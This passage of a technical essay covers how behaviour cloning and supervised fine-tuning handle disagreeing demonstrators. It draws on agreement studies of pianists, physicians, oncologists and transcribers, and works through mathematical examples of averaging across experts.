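# Noisy human demonstrations in imitation learning and the limits of imitating expert behaviour

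## What a demonstration records and why experts' demonstrations differ

Imitation learning is machine learning from records of someone else doing a task. Engineers have applied it to self-driving cars, helicopter flight, robot arms and video games, and developers of language models use it to teach a model to answer questions. The method is practical because, for example, a person can often show a robot how to grasp an object quite easily, while writing a formula that scores every possible grasp is hard (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*).

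Competent people do the same task in different ways. Only some of these differences are mistakes, and the system receives them all without labels showing which ones are.

### Policies, rewards and values

A demonstration is a record of what a person did or wrote in a given situation. The situation (also called the "state" or "context") is whatever the record includes about the circumstances, such as a camera image of the road or a question typed into a chat window. The action is what the person did next. The person is the demonstrator, a term that implies nothing about how good the demonstrations are. Most researchers say "expert" instead, but they use the word loosely. In *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026) use it for human decision makers, rules of thumb and optimisation programs. Foster and colleagues do not assume that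 their expert acts optimally.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation, or a probability for each action if the policy is random. We write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ takes action $y$ in situation $x$. A policy can also describe a demonstrator, but nobody observes that policy directly. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) stresses that the learner receives only the action the demonstrator chose. If a driver has an 80% chance of turning right at a junction and does so, the record shows the right turn but not the probability.

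The reward is a number for how good an action was in its situation: in the simplest case, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The value of a policy is the average reward it earns, which Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, take as the measure of success:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{x} \mathcal{D}(x) \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y).$$

Here $\mathcal{D}(x)$ is the probability that the system meets situation $x$. The policy's value is the average reward $r(x,y)$ over many draws, where each situation $x$ is drawn with that probability and the policy picks an action $y$. If the reward is 1 for a correct action and 0 otherwise, value is accuracy. In a task with many steps, such as driving, the rewards are summed over the steps, and the value is the average of that total.

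Imitation learning assumes that a reward exists but that the learner never observes it. The aim is to learn a policy whose value is close to the demonstrator's, using only recorded situations and the actions the demonstrator took in them.

### Copying as prediction

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to use that pile. It treats imitation as an ordinary prediction problem: given the situation, predict the demonstrated action. From a set $\Pi$ of candidate policies (all the settings of a neural network's weights, say) it picks the one that makes the $m$ recorded actions most probable, which is the same as minimising the log-loss:

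$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \; -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \pi(y_i \mid x_i).$$

Each demonstration adds a penalty that grows as the probability the policy gives the recorded action falls. The penalty is 0 at probability 1, about 0.7 at 0.5, and about 4.6 at 0.01. The formula does not include the reward $r$.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the same procedure applied to a language model. The situations are prompts and the demonstrations are written answers. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes it as a common first stage in training a model to behave as its developers want, and *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) calls it behaviour cloning outright. The one new feature is that the model produces an answer in small pieces of text called tokens, so the log-loss of an answer is a sum over its tokens:

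$$-\log \pi(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to that point. The penalty therefore falls on every word and comma of the demonstrated answer, whether or not it had anything to do with the answer being right. *RASFT* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, objects to exactly this: an expert's written solution is only one possible path to the result, and the standard loss treats it as the target behaviour throughout.

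A model can have a lower loss than another and still be much less likely to give a correct answer. Suppose a student correctly solves an equation by factoring, and the solution goes into the training data. Model A assigns probability 0.01 to that text, 0.90 to a correct solution by another method, and the rest to wrong answers. Model B assigns 0.30 to the student's text and 0.70 to wrong answers. The log loss on this item is 4.6 for model A and 1.2 for model B, so model B is the better imitator, even though it is right only 30% of the time, compared with 91% for model A.

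### The same result by other means

The invented case depends on the difference between an output and the actions that achieve it. Piano playing shows this difference because a score specifies the notes but not which fingers play them. In *Statistical Learning and Estimation of Piano Fingering*, Nakamura, Saito and Yoshii (2019) collected the finger that experienced pianists used for each note. They assume that several fingerings can suit the same passage, depending on the player's hand shape, knowledge and musical intentions. In their data, two pianists used the same finger on only 60 to 80% of notes on average.

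Similarly, two programmers can write quite different code that passes the same tests. Joshi and colleagues note that a mathematics question may have millions of valid solutions that differ in approach, detail, or just wording and spacing. They argue that someone using a language model usually wants one good answer and doesn't care whether the model reproduces the range of answers people would give. That seems right for questions with checkable answers, where a developer could also reward the result regardless of the steps.

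The line between action and output depends on the task. If the product is a printed fingering for a piano student, the choice of fingers is the output. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note more generally that some tasks require the demonstrator's exact path and others only a similar end result. Behaviour cloning has no way to make this distinction, so it matches whatever the record lists as the action.

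### Four sources of disagreement

Demonstrations can differ because of execution errors, where a demonstrator does something other than what they meant to do. For example, a typist might mean "their" but type "thier". The learner should average out such errors, and with enough typists it can, because most of them spell the word correctly and the misspellings vary.

Averaging fails when errors also affect the situations in which later actions are taken. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, model a recorded action as the intended one plus a disturbance that the demonstrator did not know about. In their airline pricing example, analysts set a profit margin, but the recorded price also depends on operating costs they could not see at the time. If a disturbance lasts, it affects both the recent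 history and the next recorded action. A learner that predicts the action from the history then mistakes part of the disturbance for the analysts' intention, and more data of the same kind will not correct the mistake. Shao and colleagues assume that a disturbance dies out after a known number of steps, so they can use the older part of the history, which the current disturbance has not affected. They say that without some such assumption, it is generally impossible to recover the demonstrator's policy from the record.

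When demonstrations differ in acceptable ways, the learner should instead pick one good way and follow it throughout. If two people walk round opposite sides of a pond to reach the same bench, both routes are correct, but the average of the two goes through the water. Switching between demonstrations partway can also fail, because actions depend on one another. Nakamura and colleagues found that the fingers pianists use on consecutive notes depend strongly on each other, so a fingering that switches between two pianists' choices from note to note may suit neither hand. A proof that begins by one method and ends by another has the same problem.

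Some differences between demonstrators are lasting. One cook, for example, consistently salts soup more heavily than another. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of lasting difference among annotators, the people who label training data. Annotators can differ in reliability, as when one without medical knowledge marks the same true claim about vitamin D as false every time. They can also differ in judgement, as when two people consistently apply different thresholds for what counts as offensive. A learner should preserve these differences, which in practice means recording who produced each demonstration. If demonstrators differ in skill, training can then give more weight to the better ones. If they differ in taste, a single averaged answer may satisfy nobody, so it is better to model the range of tastes or adapt to the user.

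The last source of differences is information that the demonstrator had and the record lacks. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) describes drones filming motorway traffic from above. The footage shows the positions and speeds of the cars but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver behind is watching. In the paper's toy version, every variable takes two values and the driver always does the right thing, for a reward of 1. When the light is left out of the record, the driver appears to take each action half the time in the same situation. A clone that reproduces those frequencies perfectly earns 0.5, the same as choosing at random, and no rule based on the footage alone does better in this example. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) has a companion case in which the data are purely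 visual and the driver reacts to a horn.

Averaging demonstrations or choosing among them does not supply the missing information. It has to be recorded, or the learner has to infer it from something that was. For example, a car that has been slowing for the past second probably has its brake light on. Zhang and colleagues also work out when the missing information does not matter. If the light had influenced the driver but not how well a given action turned out, copying the driver from the footage would have been good enough.

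Software demonstrators, like human ones, can base their decisions on information the learner lacks. Gawas and colleagues trained policies to assign arriving patients to physicians, using optimisation programs as demonstrators. Policies that learned from a program with full information about later arrivals did worse than policies that learned from a program planning under uncertainty, because the fully informed program's decisions depended on facts the learner would not have.

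### What one answer per item leaves out

Suppose a driving dataset holds two entries with identical recorded situations, but the driver brakes in one and accelerates in the other. A foot may have slipped, or either action may have been fine. One driver may always be more cautious, or a tail light that the dataset doesn't record may have been on in only one case. The two entries look the same under all four explanations, but each explanation calls for a different response. More entries of the same kind would give a better estimate of how often drivers brake in that situation, which is what a clone learns to reproduce, slips included, but they would not show which explanation is correct.

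Most datasets hold only one answer per item, so they don't show where annotators disagreed. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement in language data, notes that major public collections of human preferences either used a single annotator or merged several annotators' answers into one consensus label. It also cites an analysis of two preference datasets that preserve annotators' separate judgements. Over 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and the analysis attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to error alone.

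Chew and colleagues' notation makes the problem plain. They describe the answer of annotator $i$ to item $j$ on occasion $t$ as

$$Y_{ijt} \sim f(\mu_j + \delta_{ij},\; \beta_j,\; \rho_i,\; \sigma_{ijt}),$$

where $\mu_j$ is the shared reading of the item, $\delta_{ij}$ this annotator's own reading of it, $\beta_j$ the item's ambiguity, $\rho_i$ the annotator's lasting tendencies and $\sigma_{ijt}$ the slip of the moment. Pulling these apart takes several annotators, several items and repeat visits. One answer per item supplies a single observation for all five terms. The scheme has no term at all for facts missing from the record, since annotators and learner read the same text.

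In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decide whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or neither, with a one-sentence reason for every label. At least a month later, the same four judged all 1,933 labels and reasons, including their own, without names attached. They did not confirm about 11% of their own. Treating these labels as errors is usable but imperfect, because other annotators may still accept them. For example, one pair combined the statement that a newspaper's price "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents" with the claim that the price can reach $5. An annotator called this a contradiction and later withdrew the label, but two of the other three accepted it.

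When Chew and colleagues reanalysed these data, the link between ambiguity and error depended heavily on what they counted as an error. Judged against the consensus label, the odds of error were about nine times higher on ambiguous items, but judged against each annotator's own later verdict, they were about a third lower. So annotators who departed from the consensus on ambiguous items mostly stood by their labels. The ninefold figure should be discounted somewhat, because the measure of ambiguity came from the pattern of annotations and there were only four annotators. The reversal is still evidence against treating every departure from the majority as noise.

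Data like these take a long time to collect. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, for 500 items that need only a one-word answer. GPT-4 was the best automatic error detector that Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried, but it performed worse than humans, so it did not replace the second round. Anyone training on a large collection of essays, programs or driving logs will usually have to guess which kind of disagreement it contains.

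### From steering to text

Foster et al. and Shao et al. both trace behaviour cloning to Dean Pomerleau's 1988 work on autonomous vehicles. On an open road, a car that steers differently from the demonstrator soon ends up in a different place, often off the road, so matching the demonstrator is nearly the same as driving well.

For piano fingerings, proofs and programs, matching people is not the same as doing the task well, and researchers now apply the same loss to all of them. Testing whether closer matching makes a system better at the task requires measuring the two separately on the same system and checking whether they improve together.

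## Agreement studies of how far experts differ on the same task

How closely a system should match people depends partly on how closely people match one another. Researchers measure this inter-annotator agreement by giving the same items to several people who work separately and comparing their answers. Some studies also measure within-person variation by giving one person the same items twice, usually weeks apart and with the repeated items disguised.

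Having each expert repeat the task matters because two experts can differ for no lasting reason. If a doctor would give a different answer to the same case next month, a model trained to imitate her style partly learns what she happened to do that day.

### Percentage agreement and kappa

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two people give the same answer. It can mislead when one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose two engineers inspect the same 100 welds and pass or reject each one:

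| | B passes | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| **A rejects** | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| **Total** | 94 | 6 | 100 |

They agree on 92 welds. But each passes 94% of them, so they would agree often even if they passed and rejected welds at random at those rates. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Here $p_e = 0.94 \times 0.94 + 0.06 \times 0.06 = 0.887$, so $\kappa = (0.92 - 0.887)/(1 - 0.887) = 0.29$. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would give. The value is low here because the engineers hardly agree about bad welds: at least one of them rejected ten, but both rejected only two. If each had rejected half the welds and they had still agreed on 92, kappa would be 0.84.

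Real ratings show the same gap between percent agreement and kappa. In *Self‐Supervised App‐Based Speech Training for Children With Speech Sound Disorder*, a speech-language pathologist and a final-semester student judged whether children had pronounced certain consonants correctly. They agreed on 223 of 249 recordings (89.5%), but kappa was 0.69. The student also re-rated 104 recordings from another part of the study after two weeks and gave the same verdict on 94.

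Because kappa depends on how common each answer is, two studies with different mixes of items can report different kappas even if their raters are equally careful. Both measures also depend on what counts as the same answer. *Where Words Begin and End* (2026) cites a study in which four transcribers marked the boundaries between words in recorded speech. They chose exactly the same point for 43% of boundaries, but their marks were 26 milliseconds apart on average.

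### Different fingers on the same notes

The piano fingerings that Nakamura and colleagues collected suit an agreement study well because the notes are fixed and only the choice of fingers varies. Their dataset, PIG, covers passages from 150 pieces by 24 composers. A typical passage is a page long, or about 300 notes. The pianists had graduated from a music college or had played for more than twenty years. They chose pieces they could play and marked a printed score with the fingers they had actually used. The researchers then digitized the markings and asked the pianist to check any that looked doubtful.

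That check should have caught many slips, and every fingering in the dataset is one that an experienced player reported using. So most of the disagreement is probably acceptable variation.

Most of the pieces have a single fingering, so the comparison between players uses the thirty pieces, ten each by Bach, Mozart and Chopin, for which at least four pianists gave fingerings. The 60 to 80% agreement between two players comes from these pieces and varies by composer. Overall, the average match between one player and the others was 71.4%. Chance explains less of this than it would for yes-or-no grades. If pianists used all five fingers equally often, chance alone would give 20% agreement, and 71.4% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.64.

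Pianists disagree about the fingering of some notes much more than others. In the Bach pieces, all four players used the same finger on 39.3% of notes, two different fingers on 49.4%, and three or four on the remaining 11% or so. Some notes leave almost no choice of finger. For example, a pianist playing an octave with the right hand nearly always plays the lower note with the thumb.

To confirm that the freedom is uneven, Nakamura and colleagues compared the data with a simple random model. In the model, every note has two possible fingers, and each player independently picks the first with probability $\omega$. The chance that $j$ players all match is then

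$$M_j = \omega^j + (1-\omega)^j.$$

If two players match on 60% of notes, the low end of the observed range, the model predicts that four will match on 28%. The four players of the Bach pieces, the set with the lowest agreement, matched on 39.3%. In all three sets, agreement fell more slowly than the model predicts as players were added, as would happen if some notes have one obvious finger and others can reasonably be played with several.

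The finger combinations that players used on consecutive notes are evidence that each choice depends on the preceding notes. If the players between them use two fingers for each of two consecutive notes, four combinations are possible, but for most pairs of notes they used three or fewer. If the choices had been independent, they would have used four or more much more often.

Agreement was highest for Chopin, probably because his pieces contain more large chords, which the hand can play in fewer ways. This comparison is rough because each set has only a few players and the number differs between sets.

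No pianist in PIG fingered the same passage twice, so the data cannot separate lasting habits from choices made on the day. In *Determinants of Finger Choice in Piano Sight-Reading*, Sloboda, Clarke and colleagues (1998) had sixteen pianists at three levels of expertise sight-read seven Czerny studies twice each, from scores without printed fingerings, and took the fingerings from video. More expert pianists fingered more consistently, and consistency fell as the fingerings became harder. Sight-reading probably produces more variation than the rehearsed playing in PIG, but the result suggests that some of the disagreement among less skilled players comes from inconsistency rather than style.

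A newer collection, *PiAnnotate* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), does not fill the gap. It labels the fingers used in 153 recorded performances by fifteen elite pianists. Two music specialists reviewed the labels and settled their disagreements by consensus, but the paper reports no agreement coefficient. Even a reported coefficient would measure agreement on which finger had played a note, a question with one right answer, whereas the PIG pianists were choosing which finger to use.

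### Physicians grading the same answers

People also disagree when they judge work instead of producing it. HealthBench is a dataset for testing how well language models answer health questions. In part of it, physicians decide whether a model's answer meets one written criterion, for example about referring emergencies. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. The judgements cover 29,511 pairs of an answer and a criterion, nearly all graded by exactly two physicians.

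The graders disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so two people grading at random at that rate would disagree on about 35%. On this rough calculation, kappa is a little under 0.4.

Borgohain and Mariathas then tried to locate the source of the variation. They gave each judgement the value 1 if the physician marked the criterion as met and 0 if not, and fitted the model

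$$y = \mu + a_{\text{physician}} + b_{\text{criterion}} + \varepsilon,$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a$ is how lenient this physician is, $b$ is how easy this criterion is to meet, and $\varepsilon$, the residual, is everything else. Physician identity accounted for 2.4% of the variance and the criterion for 15.8%, leaving 81.8% in the residual. So very little of the variation comes from some physicians being generally stricter than others. When the researchers removed the votes of the seven physicians with the most unusual grading, the disagreement rate changed by only 0.06 percentage points.

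The residual is harder to interpret. Borgohain and Mariathas treat it as inconsistency in judgement, but their model has no term for the case. If both physicians pass a good answer and both fail a bad one on the same criterion, the difference between the two answers goes into the residual even though the physicians agree completely.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. For yes-or-no grades, the variance within a case is half the rate at which pairs of graders disagree. Pairs disagree about 22% of the time, so the variance within a case is 0.11 out of a total of 0.18, or roughly 60%. Subtracting the 2.4% for physician identity leaves a little under 60% of the total for disagreement about particular cases. The rest of the 81.8% residual, about 23% of the total variance and more than a quarter of the residual, reflects differences between answers that the graders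 saw in the same way. Disagreement is still the largest part of the variance, but it is smaller than the residual suggests.

Missing information explains some of the disagreement. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled the health questions by type of uncertainty, and these labels covered 8,526 of the cases:

| Type of uncertainty in the question | Cases with disagreement | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
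| None | 13.2% | (baseline) |
| Real medical ambiguity only | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of disagreement on questions with a given kind of uncertainty to the odds on questions with none. Missing context or unclear wording more than doubled the odds, while real medical ambiguity made no detectable difference. One plausible reason is that physicians can agree that medicine has no settled answer and then judge whether the response conveys this. But if a question leaves out the patient's age, each physician has to assume one, and their assumptions may differ.

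This suggests that some disagreement would disappear if graders had fuller information, although nobody added the missing details and had the cases graded again. Most of it would remain, since the labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas also could not reliably predict which cases physicians would dispute. A classifier using a numerical summary of the full text did no better than chance, and one using simple features such as length did only slightly better.

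### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Borgohain and Mariathas take their vocabulary from *Noise* (2021), a book on professional judgement by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. The book divides unwanted variation in judgement into level noise, pattern noise and occasion noise. When teachers mark essays, for example, there is level noise if one teacher gives lower marks than her colleagues across the board. There is pattern noise if a teacher gives average marks overall but is unusually hard on essays with weak openings, and occasion noise if a teacher gives the same essay a B on Monday and a C on Friday.

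With the same indices as in Chew and colleagues' formula (person $i$, item $j$, occasion $t$), a judgement is

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + L_i + P_{ij} + O_{ijt},$$

where $\mu_j$ is the average judgement of the item and $L$, $P$ and $O$ are the level, pattern and occasion terms. If the three terms are independent, their variances add up to the total noise. The term $\mu_j$ is the one that the HealthBench model lacks.

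Separating pattern noise from occasion noise requires the same person to judge the same case more than once, and no physician in the HealthBench data did so. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists re-examined samples with atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) and agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. From this they suggest that occasion noise might make up 20 to 40% of their residual. This estimate is a guess based on a different task, and atypia is a borderline diagnosis on which pathologists also disagree with each other unusually often.

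People can be consistent in their overall ratings but inconsistent about the reasons for them. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), one Italian and one German specialist rated spoken descriptions of film scenes, which let blind viewers follow the action, and later rated some of them again. Their overall quality ratings agreed well with their earlier ones, with kappas of 0.72 and 0.80. Agreement on specific faults varied widely, with kappas between 0.56 and 0.72 for ungrammatical wording but 0.04 for a "contextual gap", hardly better than chance. If the raters seldom used that label, its rarity may also have lowered the kappa, as with the rejected welds.

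The word "noise" suits exam marks and diagnoses better than it suits demonstrations. If a pianist with small hands always avoids a certain stretch, her fingering would count as pattern noise even though nothing is wrong with it. Occasion noise can also include acceptable variation, since one person may know several good ways to do a task.

### Outlines of organs and tumours

Before radiotherapy, doctors draw around the organ or tumour on each slice of a scan so that the machine knows where to aim. Kappa suits this badly because, as *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?* (2025) points out, it measures agreement on categories and does not capture how far two shapes overlap. Researchers usually report the Dice coefficient instead:

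$$\text{Dice}(A,B) = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|},$$

which is twice the shared area or volume divided by the sum of the two. It is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that do not touch.

Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, ran an unusually careful test of within-person variation. Two oncologists, each with over ten years' experience, outlined organs on scans of fifteen patients and did so again at least two weeks later. The researchers told them that they would see thirty patients, renumbered the repeated scans, and left out two patients whose anatomy would have been easy to recognise. The average Dice scores were:

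| Organ | First doctor, repeated | Second doctor, repeated | First against second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Rectum | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Bladder | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

For the bladder, the two doctors' outlines differed from each other hardly more than each doctor's own repeated outlines did. Their prostate and rectum outlines differed consistently, but much of the mismatch also appeared when one doctor repeated the work. The gap between the two comparisons is larger when measured by the greatest distance between outlines, after excluding the most extreme 5% of distances. For the prostate, this distance was about 6 mm between one doctor's two outlines and 16 mm between the two doctors' outlines. Because the study had only two doctors, both from one hospital, the figures describe this pair better than oncologists in general.

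Other studies disagree about how much more two experts differ from each other than one expert differs from their own earlier work. In *Multicenter Validation of Foundation Model Adaptation for Automated Pancreatic Tumor Delineation*, two radiologists outlining tumours on 30 scans had an average Dice score of 0.742, while one who repeated 30 scans after three weeks scored 0.838. But in *A deep learning model based on multiphase DCE-MRI for preoperative prediction*, which concerns breast tumours, one radiologist's outlines repeated after four weeks matched slightly less well (0.89) than two radiologists' outlines did (0.91).

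Agreement also varies with what the doctors are outlining. *Feasibility of automated AI-based contouring and stable radiomic feature assessment* reports Dice scores between doctors of 0.96 for the bladder and 0.59 for the penile bulb, a small structure near the prostate. Part of this gap arises because the same shift in an outline lowers Dice more for a small target. If two people draw the same square 1 mm apart, Dice is 0.98 for a 50 mm square and 0.90 for a 10 mm square. *Inter-Observer Reproducibility of [18F]FDG PET/CT Radiomic Features in Primary Breast Carcinoma* shows the pattern in real scans, with an average of 0.777 for tumours under 5 cubic centimetres and 0.902 for those over 50. A low score on a small target therefore does not necessarily mean that the doctors were less careful or the edges harder to see.

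### Transcripts of the same recording

Researchers compare transcripts of speech by word error rate, which is the number of words they must substitute, delete or insert to turn one transcript into the other, divided by the number of words in the reference transcript. When both transcripts were made by people, this rate measures how much the two transcribers disagree rather than how many errors either of them made.

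Transcripts of clear speech differ little. In *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026), people transcribed 100 clips twice, and the two versions differed by 2.57%. Disagreement is much higher for police radio. *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication* (2024) compared 23 transcribers and found that the professionals among them differed from the others by a median of 25.9%. The transcribers disagreed most often about the marker "(unintelligible)", so much of the disagreement was over whether the words could be made out at all.

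Transcripts also differ for reasons other than poor sound. In *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts*, Heuser, Kendall and colleagues (2024) compared four professional transcripts of the same ten hours of interviews with speakers of African American English. Linguists had made one for a research collection, and two transcription companies made the other three. The transcripts differed from one another by 10 to 20%.

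Heuser and colleagues added two machine transcripts to the comparison and sorted the differences by likely source. The largest group they could identify came from whether to keep each "um", false start and repetition, even though the team had asked both companies for verbatim transcripts. The next largest group involved grammar, where one version had a feature of African American English and another had the standard English form. Choices such as "gonna" or "going to" accounted for few differences.

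A transcript can be perfectly good without every "um", but changing a speaker's grammar is more serious because it may misrepresent what they said. The word error rate counts both kinds of change equally. The two most similar transcripts came from the same company, whose transcribers share a style guide. The guide may have made their choices more alike without helping them hear the speech more accurately.

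How much transcribers differ also depends on the time and care they take. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017) gives 4% as a widely cited figure for human error on conversational speech, with disagreement rising to 9.6% for quick transcription. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) puts human error on a set of calls between friends and family at 6.8%, while an earlier team had found 11.3% on the same calls. The lower figure came from the best of three transcribers after a colleague had checked the work, and it was lower mainly because this transcriber left out fewer words.

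None of the four transcripts in Heuser and colleagues' study was a deliberate repeat by the same person, so the study's figures combine lasting differences in style with whatever each transcriber would have changed on a second attempt. The outlining studies don't show how much each contributes.

### Agreement and correctness

*Human and Automatic Speech Recognition Performance on German Oral History Interviews* (2022) estimates a "human word error rate" but notes that this is, strictly speaking, the difference between two transcribers. The same caution applies to all these measures, because two people can give different answers without either being wrong unless the task has a single right answer. Even then, comparing their answers does not show who is wrong.

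Experts can also agree because they started from the same draft. In a second phase of their experiment, Arjmandi and colleagues asked both oncologists to correct outlines drawn by a commercial AI program. Agreement between the doctors on the prostate rose from 0.78 to 0.89. But the corrected prostate and rectum outlines were generally no closer than the doctors' hand-drawn ones to a reference agreed by a panel of three specialists. The researchers suspect that the doctors sometimes accepted the program's outlines too readily.

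Detecting a mistake that experts share requires evidence beyond a comparison of their answers. In *Quantitative 3-T multi-parametric MRI and step-section pathology of recurrent prostate cancer patients*, two experienced radiologists marked suspected tumours on scans, and pathologists examined the tissue. In five patients the radiologists' outlines did not overlap with the tumour, and in three of these both radiologists had missed it.

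*Improving Delineation of True Tumor Volume With Multimodal MRI* found a similar problem in rats with brain tumours. The observers' outlines overlapped well, with a shared volume equal to 76% of the volume either had marked. But before radiotherapy, the tumours they outlined averaged 95 microlitres, whereas microscopy of tissue samples gave 134. Because the observers tended to err in the same direction, averaging more such outlines would have reduced the random variation but not removed the shared error.

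## Mathematical results on copying several experts

Behaviour cloning is a fixed procedure, so one can work out what it produces when the demonstrators disagree. Any shortfall that remains with unlimited data comes from the method itself. When data is limited, the result also depends on what the learner can assume about the demonstrators or the task.

### The average of the demonstrators

Suppose demonstrator $k$ follows policy $\pi_k$ and supplies a share $w_k$ of the recorded answers. In situation $x$, answer $y$ then appears in the data with probability

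$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_k w_k\, \pi_k(y \mid x).$$

This distribution is the mixture of the demonstrators. The average log-loss of a policy $\pi$ in that situation has two parts:

$$-\sum_y p(y \mid x)\log \pi(y \mid x) = -\sum_y p(y \mid x)\log p(y \mid x) + \sum_y p(y \mid x)\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}.$$

The first part does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero if $\pi$ equals $p$ and positive otherwise. With unlimited data, cloning therefore returns the mixture if the candidate policies include it. For example, if 3% of the recorded answers contain a slip, 3% of the copy's answers will too.

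In a task with one step, putting the mixture into the formula for value gives

$$V(p) = \sum_k w_k\, V(\pi_k).$$

For example, suppose three doctors each answer a random third of the questions and are right 90%, 80% and 40% of the time. The copy is then right 70% of the time, which is better than the weakest doctor but worse than the other two. If the best doctor gets the hardest cases instead, the copy's average reward still equals that of the recorded answers, but this is no longer the average of the doctors' abilities.

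A model that imitates several demonstrators is limited to their average performance only if it samples answers with the learned probabilities. Low-temperature sampling, which favours the most probable answers, can exceed that average if most demonstrators are right and their errors are spread across different wrong answers.

### The average of the actions

When actions are numbers, such as steering angles, engineers often minimise the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions instead of the log-loss. For a prediction $a$ and a recorded action $Y$,

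$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a-Y)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + \big(a - \mathbb{E}[Y]\big)^2,$$

so the best prediction is the mean action. Suppose half the drivers pass an obstacle one metre to the left of its centre and half pass one metre to the right. Steering straight at it gives an average squared error of 1. Passing on the right gives an error of 0 on half the records and 4 on the other half, for an average of 2. So the route with the lowest loss is the one that hits the obstacle, although no driver took it.

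*Primary-Fine Decoupling for Action Generation in Robotic Imitation* (2026) splits the error that remains at the mean into variation within each route and the distance between routes. If the drivers on each side vary by about 10 cm, the variation within routes contributes 0.01 and the distance between them contributes 1, so 99% of the loss comes from having two routes. Recording more drivers only gives a more precise estimate of the middle.

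*Behavior Transformers* (2022) points out that squared error is a special case of log-loss, and that the two lead to the same policy if the learner models the actions in each situation as a single bell curve of fixed width. The harm comes from allowing only one peak, which makes the policy average different experts' actions, so the paper lets the policy combine several bell curves. A language model does not have this problem because it gives each possible token its own probability instead of averaging words.

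This error also occurs in real systems. In *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023), a robot trained to copy 100 demonstrations, half going each way round an obstacle, pushed its block straight ahead. In road tests for *Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models* (2023), a model trained with squared error scored 89% on a measure of swerving towards side roads, against 33 to 66% for five models that can represent several actions. Each figure comes from only nine passes, and the models that swerved less did not require fewer interventions overall, probably because few stretches of road offered a choice.

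*Diffusion-2BC* (2026) notes that a finite network trained on squared error may settle on one of the routes instead of their mean. The paper counts this as a failure too, because its aim is to reproduce the full range of driving strategies. If the goal is only to get past the obstacle, always going left is fine.

Policies that can represent several routes may still sometimes choose a path between them. Many of these policies draw a random number and turn it into an action through a smooth function. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a function must either change sharply between the demonstrated actions or produce some actions between them. Suppose the random number is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and changing it by 0.1 moves the car's path by at most one metre. Moving the path from half a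 metre left of the obstacle's centre to half a metre right then takes at least a tenth of the range, so at least 10% of runs aim within half a metre of the centre.

### Two pianists and four notes

In tasks with several steps, a policy can also fail by switching between demonstrators partway. Suppose half the data comes from a pianist who plays four notes with fingers 1–2–3–4, counting from the thumb, and half from another who plays them with 2–3–4–5. A policy whose only input is the current note learns to use each pianist's finger for that note half the time.

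If it chooses separately for each note, there are $2^4 = 16$ equally likely sequences. Only two of them follow one pianist throughout, so the probability of a coherent fingering is $2/16 = 1/8$. For ten notes, it would be 1 in 512. Neither pianist has tried any of the mixed sequences. Some may be playable, but others repeat a finger on consecutive notes or leave an awkward gap.

The repair is to let each choice depend on the earlier ones:

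$$\pi(y_1,\ldots,y_4) = \pi(y_1)\,\pi(y_2 \mid y_1)\,\pi(y_3 \mid y_1,y_2)\,\pi(y_4 \mid y_1,y_2,y_3).$$

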